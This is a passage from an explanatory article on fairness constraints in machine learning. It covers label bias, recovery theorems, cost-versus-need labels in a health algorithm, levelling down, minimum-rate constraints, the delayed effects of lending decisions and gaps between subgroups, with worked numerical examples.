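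The theorem also assumes that, on the unbiased data, the best classifier accepts the same share of each group and has the same error rate in both, with errors falling at random. Together these conditions make the groups' base rates equal, which removes the conflict between equalised odds and calibration. Blum and Stangl also assume unlimited data and a training method that finds the best constrained classifier.

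If the only bias is that positive cases from Group B are missing, equalised odds works under the same condition as equal opportunity, because removing those cases at random changes neither the TPR nor the FPR of the best classifier. Equalised odds fails when labels are wrong, for the reason given in the hiring example.

Blum and Stangl also considered giving Group B's positive cases more weight until its base rate matches Group A's. This corrects for either missing positives or wrong labels, but can fail when several biases occur together. Suppose Group B has 300 positives and 900 negatives, and Group A has the same base rate of 25%. If two thirds of Group B's negatives go missing and half its positives are labelled negative, the data contain 150 recorded positives and 450 recorded negatives. Group B's recorded base rate is still 25%, so the method leaves the weights unchanged even though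 half the positives have the wrong label.

They say demographic parity also fails under wrong labels. In the hiring example, however, it leads to the same rule as equal opportunity, because wrong ratings do not change how many people pass the test.

### Weaker assumptions

In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) showed that the two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient in Blum and Stangl's setting. They then extended the result to error rates that vary from person to person, up to a maximum of η.

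In this extension, recovery is possible only if the best classifier is already fair on the true data, and equal base rates don't guarantee that. If half of each group were competent but the best rule were wrong about 10% of men and 30% of women, its TPRs could be 0.90 for men and 0.70 for women. Equal opportunity would then exclude the best rule even with perfect records. The best classifier is often unfair on the true data when features are less informative about one group.

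For arbitrary populations, Sharma and Deshpande let the classifier abstain on people whose chance of a positive label is near 50%. If the same inequalities hold and the best abstaining classifier satisfies equal opportunity, enforcing equal opportunity recovers the right decisions for everyone else. Someone else still has to decide the uncertain cases, and there may be many of them.

Another version covers any type of model, but requires the best model to remain the best when the chances of a positive label shift slightly. It holds only for much less bias. If the permitted shift is about 5% and nobody is missing from the data, up to 25% of Group B's positives can be mislabelled when the group is a fifth of the population, but only 10% when it is half. Positive and negative cases must also be missing from the data at nearly equal rates.

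### Experiments with known bias

Researchers can test these ideas by starting with labels they treat as true, corrupting the training labels in a known way, and scoring the models against the originals. Wick, Panda and Tristan did this in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), using artificial data and COMPAS. They enforced demographic parity rather than equalised odds, and measured performance by F1, a score that combines precision and TPR.

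When the true labels were unrelated to group membership, the fairer classifiers often did worse on the corrupted labels and better on the true ones, and their advantage grew with the amount of corruption. When Wick and colleagues left the real difference in COMPAS rearrest rates in place, fairness lowered performance on the true labels when label bias was small and raised it only when the bias was large enough.

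They also removed positive cases of the protected group from the training data while keeping label bias at 20%. Two standard fairness methods overcorrected and became unfair to the other group because they equalised rates on a sample that no longer resembled the population. A method that equalised acceptance rates on unlabelled people from the full population did not overcorrect.

Real data with two sets of labels are rarer. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, used records of 856 school pupils that include both people's guesses about how each pupil would do and the actual results. They trained models on the guesses. The fairer models were less accurate when scored against other guesses, but more accurate when scored against the actual results. The methods with the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the guesses did worse on the actual results. This is direct evidence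 that biased test labels can reverse a ranking of methods, though it comes from one small data set, and the actual results may also be biased.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measured how much damage wrong labels do when no fairness constraint is applied. They changed a share of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative and tested on unaltered data. The table gives the resulting TPR gaps and how well the other features predict group membership.

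| Data and groups | No labels changed | 20% changed | All changed | AUC for predicting the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, men and women | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Chest X-rays, men and women | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| COMPAS, white and Black people | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Census employment, white people and others | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

The gap between groups grew most where the features reveal group membership, because the model can then learn to treat the groups differently. Where the features do not reveal it, the wrong labels lower the true positive rate of both groups. Constraining the gap would then correct little, although the model has become less accurate.

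Fairness methods can also fail to correct the bias. *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (2025) tested the FairBatch method on photographs of faces with heavy label bias added. FairBatch lowered accuracy from 77.0% to 72.1% and left the gap in error rates almost unchanged. *FairSelect* (2026) tested fairness methods on synthetic and clinical data and found that only a minority of runs with a single method improved fairness, though combinations of methods did better on average.

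### Predicting cost instead of need

A label can be recorded correctly and still measure the wrong thing. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, *Science*, 2019) studied a commercial program that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. By industry estimates, programs of this type assessed about 200 million people a year. This one predicted each patient's medical costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they faced more barriers to getting care.

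Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the care programme automatically. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

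That simulation measures the size of the disparity, not the effect of a new label. To estimate that effect, the researchers trained new models on three labels and compared the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
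| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. A hospital would see this as a loss of accuracy if it judged the models by cost, but as a gain if it judged them by illness. The manufacturer confirmed the bias on its own national data. Black patients had more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores, and a label that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%.

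Checking for equal error rates on the cost label would not have found the fault. Suppose 100 White and 100 Black patients are equally sick, but 80 of the White patients and only 50 of the Black patients go on to have high costs. A perfect predictor of high costs satisfies equalised odds, but it misses 20 sick White patients and 50 sick Black patients. All 70 count as correct refusals because they did not have high costs. The real program was imperfect but well calibrated for cost. In the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

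The recovery theorem does not guarantee that equal opportunity would have corrected the program either. Black patients in the study averaged more chronic illnesses (1.9 against 1.2), so base rates of need were probably unequal. The sick patients with low costs were also unlikely to be a random selection, since poverty and distance from a clinic affect who gets treatment.

### Better data instead of a constraint

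Better data can raise accuracy and narrow gaps even when the labels are correct. In the lending example, suppose new features raised Group 2's TPR to 0.80 and lowered its FPR to 0.20, the same as Group 1's. The equalised odds violation would fall to zero, and overall accuracy would rise from 75% to 80%. Adjusting the original model's decisions to equalise the rates instead lowers accuracy to 70%.

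Collecting more examples from a group helps if a model does badly on that group because it was trained on too few of them. Ceccon and colleagues found that a shortage of examples was seldom the main problem in their data. Removing 80% of the disadvantaged group from the training data barely changed the TPR gap in most cases. Removing the whole group clearly widened it in only two of eight comparisons, from 0.08 to 0.21 between men and women in Adult and from 0.01 to 0.06 in the X-rays.

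More examples with the same biased labels may even do harm. When Ceccon and colleagues mislabelled 20% of the disadvantaged group's positives, training without that group gave a smaller gap than including it in six of the eight comparisons. Most of these differences were well within the variation between runs, so they are weak evidence for leaving a group out, but they suggest checking the labels before paying for more data.

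In the largest study of better features, *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) analysed American property taxes using 26 million sales in 2,844 counties. Local assessors estimate what each home would sell for, and the tax is meant to be proportional to that value. An assessor with little information tends to put every home too close to the average. Homes worth $100,000 and $300,000 might be assessed at $150,000 and $250,000, so the owner of the cheaper home pays tax on 150% of its value and the other owner on 83%. Features that moved the estimates to $110,000 and $290,000 would make them more accurate and fairer.

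Smith and colleagues first compared models that used three property features with models that used all available features. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 of 2,059 counties, and both improved in 907 of those. They then added neighbourhood census data to the official assessments. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 238 of 1,619 counties, and both improved in 229 of those.

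The fairness measure here tests whether cheaper homes are assessed at a higher share of their sale price than expensive ones, which is different from equalised odds. Assessments can become more accurate but less fair by this measure, for example when successful appeals correct real errors mostly for wealthy owners. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their assessments four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth.

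The study also compares models with more and less data, not models with and without a constraint. It shows that many assessors could improve accuracy and fairness at once, but an assessor who already used all the available data might still have to give up some accuracy for fairness.

### When nobody knows the bias

An employer could not tell from the ratings in the worked example whether the managers were biased. The ratings would be the same if the managers had rated everyone correctly and only a quarter of the women were competent. Equal opportunity would then lead to the same rule, hiring everyone who passes, but accuracy would really fall from 77.5% to 72.5%.

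Ceccon and colleagues propose looking for label bias by checking whether a model separates recorded positives from recorded negatives less well in one group. In the hiring example, this check would flag the women's ratings. It would also flag them if every rating were right but the test predicted women's performance less well, so it can identify labels worth investigating but cannot show that they are wrong.

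Checking whether the labels are biased requires a second measurement that does not share the suspected bias. Obermeyer and colleagues could detect the problem with using cost as the label because they also had diagnoses and laboratory results for the same patients. The employer could have assessors re-examine a random sample of past work without knowing whether a man or a woman did it. Without such evidence, the claim that the constraint raises accuracy rests on an assumption about the labels.

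## Who bears the loss

Average accuracy does not show which group's accuracy falls. In the lending example, correcting the decisions to satisfy equalised odds exactly lowers Group 1's accuracy by ten points and changes no decision in Group 2. The lender could also equalise the rates in other ways.

| Route to equal error rates | TPR and FPR in both groups | Accuracy in both groups |
|---|---|---|
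| Worsen decisions about Group 1 | 0.70 and 0.30 | 70% |
| Improve predictions for Group 2 halfway and worsen decisions about Group 1 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 75% |
| Improve predictions for Group 2 | 0.80 and 0.20 | 80% |

A lender that can only correct a finished model has to take the first route, because it cannot raise Group 2's ROC curve.

A single rate is easier to raise because the lender can accept more mistakes of the other kind. To raise Group 2's TPR to 0.80, it could approve a random third of the applicants the model refused. That adds 40 repayers and 140 defaulters, a net loss of 100 correct decisions. Lowering Group 1's TPR to 0.70 instead loses only 50, so a lender that wants equal TPRs and the highest accuracy will do that.

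### The levelling-down objection

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down, a term from moral philosophy. If equality is all that matters, making everyone equally badly off is an improvement on an unequal state in which everyone is better off. Critics of strict egalitarianism reply that a change cannot be an improvement if it benefits nobody. A well-known legal example is Jackson, Mississippi, which closed its public swimming pools rather than integrate them, a decision the US Supreme Court upheld in 1971.

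Their main example is a program that screens for lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients. The hospital can first reclassify the least certain "low risk" Black patients as high risk, which finds more cancers but also leads to more unnecessary scans. If a gap remains when further scans cost too much, the hospital can close it only by reclassifying some white patients as low risk. This leaves more white patients with undiagnosed cancer without helping any Black patients.

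Mittelstadt and colleagues object only to losses that don't benefit another group. They argue that fairness methods cause such losses because researchers require equality and then maximise accuracy. Both groups have uncertain decisions, and changing these reduces accuracy the least, so a typical method raises the rate being equalised in one group and lowers it in the other.

### Evidence from images and tables

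The clearest cases of levelling down come from image models. In a 2022 study cited by Mittelstadt and colleagues, Zietlow and colleagues found that most fairness methods in computer vision equalised true positive rates by lowering every group's average rate. None of the methods used held-out data to measure error rates, so the models had probably just become worse overall.

Cherepanova and colleagues found something similar in face recognition. They trained a network to hide a person's sex from an adversary, applying the penalty to images of either men or women. The table gives accuracy on people who were not in the training data.

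| | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 94.1% | 89.5% | 4.6 points |
| Strongest penalty, on images of men | 87.7% | 85.9% | 1.8 points |
| Strongest penalty, on images of women | 92.2% | 83.8% | 8.4 points |

The gap narrowed only when both men and women lost accuracy and men lost more. In the same study's chest X-ray experiment, the equalised odds penalty lowered the average AUC on the large validation set from 0.753 to 0.739 for men and from 0.753 to 0.742 for women. The average gap stayed the same.

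Methods for tabular data usually shift positive predictions from the privileged group to the unprivileged group. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) tested eight methods, and all of them lowered the privileged group's selection rate, TPR and FPR and raised the unprivileged group's. Depending on the method, the unprivileged group's TPR rose by a large amount in 22% to 88% of tasks, and its selection rate did so in 38% to 84%. The study calls this pattern zero-sum. But when a group's TPR and FPR both rise, it gets more approvals and not necessarily better predictions, so whether it gains depends on how much false positives harm its members.

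Mittelstadt and colleagues saw the same pattern when they ran example code from Fairlearn and AIF360. They concede that such results do not show whether the privileged group's loss was necessary. When a study publishes only the gap between groups, readers cannot even tell whether each group did better or worse.

Some methods help the worse-served group. *FairGen* (2026) added synthetic medical images to the training data, and in one comparison by sex, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.74 for men, the worse-served group. Improving overall accuracy helps less reliably. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) compared ways of adapting large pretrained models to detect eight conditions, and the most accurate approach did not consistently narrow the gaps by race, sex or camera view.

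### When lowering one group's performance may be justified

The objection is weaker when decisions share out something scarce. If a clinic can follow up only 100 patients, each place given to one group is a place another group cannot have. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that removing an unjustified advantage can be right in such cases, but not in cancer detection, where finding one patient's tumour does not prevent the program from finding another's.

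Lending is somewhere in between. The loans Group 1 loses in the example do not go to Group 2, so Group 2 gains nothing directly. It might gain indirectly if borrowers from the two groups compete, for instance as shopkeepers on the same street.

Another defence, from Hardt and colleagues, is that the constraint rewards better predictions for the worse-served group. Suppose better data would raise Group 2's TPR by one point and lower its FPR by one point. Without a constraint, the lender gains 10 correct decisions. Under equalised odds it gains 20, because it can also improve its decisions about Group 1 by the same amount. If Group 2 had only 100 members, the gain would be one correct decision without the constraint and 11 with it.

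Mittelstadt and colleagues allow this use of levelling down as temporary pressure. They compare it to the decision by Benton County, Oregon, to stop issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state resolved whether same-sex couples could marry. The pressure works only if the developer bears the loss and can address its cause. In cancer screening, patients would bear much of the loss while they waited for a better model.

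### Minimum performance for every group

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality constraints with minimum rate constraints, which require a rate such as the TPR to reach a set level in every group. Lowering the better-served group's rate does not help meet such a constraint. The table applies minimum TPRs to the lending example, where the lender raises Group 2's TPR by approving some of that group's refused applicants at random.

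| | Group 1 TPR | Group 2 TPR | Group 2 FPR | Group 1 accuracy | Group 2 accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Equal opportunity | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 75% | 70% | 72.5% |
| Minimum TPR of 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 80% | 65% | 72.5% |
| Minimum TPR of 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 80% | 60% | 70% |

A minimum true positive rate (TPR) of 0.75 lowers overall accuracy as much as equal opportunity does, but 20 more creditworthy people in Group 2 get loans and nobody in Group 1 loses one. It also leads to 70 more defaults in Group 2, which harm those borrowers as well as the lender. A minimum TPR is therefore most attractive where a false positive does little harm, for example where it only leads to an extra scan.

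The lender could also cap the FPR. But it cannot give Group 2 a TPR of 0.75 and an FPR of 0.25 with its current predictions, so it would need better features or have to stop using the model.

Mittelstadt and colleagues tested minimum selection rates on census income data. As they raised the minimum, the rate for women rose until it matched the rate for men, and then both rose together. Reaching equality this way lowered accuracy more than ordinary demographic parity did, although only demographic parity lowered accuracy for men. They used training data to keep the curves clear, so the results do not show how well a minimum holds for new people.

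A related approach concentrates training on whichever group currently has the higher loss. When Cherepanova and colleagues tried it on chest X-rays, the average validation AUC rose from 0.753 for both sexes to 0.758 for men and 0.762 for women. In face recognition, it barely narrowed the gap on new people.

### When a tighter constraint hurts everyone

Tightening a constraint can make both groups and the lender worse off. Suppose the lender in the lending example earns one unit from each repaid loan and loses 2.5 units on each default. The table shows the most profitable way to meet each limit on the violation.

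| Slack | Approved in Group 1 | Approved in Group 2 | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 560 | 0 | 280 |
| 0.10 | 560 | 460 | 110 |
| 0.05 | 280 | 230 | 55 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A slack of 0.10 helps Group 2, because the lender can keep its profitable loans to Group 1 only by lending to Group 2 as well. Below 0.10, each reduction in slack forces the lender to make less use of its good predictions for Group 1, and it lends less to both groups. At zero slack, it would lose money at any TPR and FPR shared by the two groups, so it stops lending.

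Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, prove a similar result for support vector machines, a type of linear classifier. They use the covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues and measure a group's welfare by the share of its members who are approved. As the constraint tightens, the classifier's weights change gradually, but individual decisions flip at particular points. The constraint controls average distances from the decision boundary, so the next decision to flip may be an approval that becomes a refusal. This lowers one group's welfare without raising the other's, and the training loss rises.

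When Hu and Chen tightened the fairness constraint on census data, the approval rates for men and women rose and fell irregularly, and some stricter constraints lowered both rates. They conclude that always preferring the "fairer" classifier violates the Pareto principle, which rules out an option if another is better for everyone.

Part of their theory concerns ranges in which the training loss rises but no decision changes, so nobody gains and accuracy doesn't fall. Counting every approval as a benefit is also doubtful in lending, since 180 of the 460 people approved in Group 2 at a slack of 0.10 would default.

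### Later effects on borrowers

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model what happens to borrowers after a lending decision. Repayment raises a borrower's credit score, default lowers it, and refusal leaves it unchanged. The lender maximises profit, with or without a fairness criterion. The researchers calculate how each group's average score changes.

Suppose repaying a loan adds 50 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting removes 100. A loan then raises the borrower's expected score if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. If the lender earns one unit on a repaid loan and loses four on a default, it breaks even when the chance of repayment is 80%.

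| | Small group | Large group |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 90% chance of repaying | 40 | 800 |
| People with a 40% chance of repaying | 60 | 200 |
| Would repay | 60 | 800 |
| TPR if the lender approves only the safer people | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Without a constraint, the lender approves only the safer applicants, and the small group's average score rises by 14 points. The lender can satisfy equal opportunity most cheaply by also approving 45 of the small group's riskier applicants. Of those 45, 18 repay and 27 default, and the group's average score falls by four points instead.

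The result depends on the group being small. If both groups had 1,000 members, the lender would lose less by refusing safer applicants in the large group, so it would level down instead.

Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to a disadvantaged group. Suppose an unconstrained lender would approve 30% of one group and 60% of another, but these approvals would include 90% of the first group's repayers and only 80% of the second's. Equalising the TPRs would then reduce lending to the first group, which already has the lower approval rate. Liu and colleagues show that this can happen when there is wide inequality within the disadvantaged group.

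They also prove that an unconstrained lender never lowers a group's average score if, as here, the lender's break-even point is stricter than the borrower's. The model covers one round of lending and assumes that people with the same score are equally likely to repay, whatever their group. If the lender underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores, it lends that group too little, and fairness criteria are less likely to do harm.

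Liu and colleagues suggest maximising the disadvantaged group's average score directly, subject to a limit on lost profit. In this example, the lender would lend to anyone whose chance of repaying is between two thirds and 80%. These borrowers would benefit on average, but the lender would lose money. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) builds limits on later effects into training. Both approaches depend on a reliable estimate of how decisions affect people.

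Later effects can also favour the constraint. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) extends this model to the lender's future costs. The lender breaks even on an applicant with an 80% chance of repaying. If repaying the loan raises that chance to 85%, the next loan earns 0.25 units on average. If the applicant defaults, the lender can refuse the next application and lose nothing more. Approval is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 units in the next round, and refusal is worth nothing.

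Valdrighi and colleagues prove that, under such conditions, giving fairness little or no weight can hurt the lender without helping applicants. The result is strongest for a criterion that improves the worst-off group's outcome, because this never lowers any group's acceptance rate. A criterion that equalises outcomes can lower the better-off group's rate, so for the result to hold, the lender must also gain more from one group than it loses from the other.

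A lender's predictions can become more accurate because its policy left applicants worse off. For example, if defaults lower some applicants' chance of repaying from 50% to 30%, their next outcome becomes easier to predict. Better accuracy after deployment is therefore not evidence that the policy helped anyone.

### Gaps inside groups

A model can have equal rates for men and women but larger gaps between other groups. Suppose a medical model detects a disease with the TPRs below, and each of the four groups has the same number of patients with the disease.

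| | Before | After equalising by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Younger men | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Older men | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Younger women | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Older women | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Gap between men and women | 0.10 | 0 |
| Gap between younger and older patients | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The training method changes whichever decisions it can change with the least loss of accuracy, and these may be concentrated in one age group. Cherepanova and colleagues reported such an effect in chest X-ray experiments, where a penalty on the difference in loss between the sexes reduced their gap in AUC for one lung condition from 0.088 to 0.016 but widened the gaps between age groups. The test set was small even for comparing two sexes, so the figures for age groups are very uncertain.

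Their face recognition results are based on more data. They trained a model with wider margins for women, then tested it on photographs labelled by race. Accuracy fell for all four racial groups. The drop was 4.6 points for people labelled Asian, who already had the lowest accuracy, and 2.6 points for those labelled Indian, who had the highest.

A developer can constrain the smaller groups directly, but the amount of data needed grows quickly. Two sexes, two racial groups and four age bands make 16 groups, and equalised odds needs a TPR and an FPR for each. Telling a violation of 0.10 from none takes about 1,000 people for each rate, so the developer needs about 32,000 people if they are spread evenly across groups and labels. If the rarest combination of group and label makes up 0.5% of the population, a random sample would have to include about 200,000 people to contain 1,000 from that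 combination.

Gaps that arise by chance also grow with the number of groups. If all 16 groups had a true TPR of 0.75 and 50 positive cases each, the largest measured gap between any two would average about 22 percentage points, compared with seven if there were only two groups. Exact equality holds all 16 groups to the performance the model can achieve on those that are hardest to predict. A minimum rate avoids this because it affects only the groups below it, but checking it requires just as many cases from each small group.
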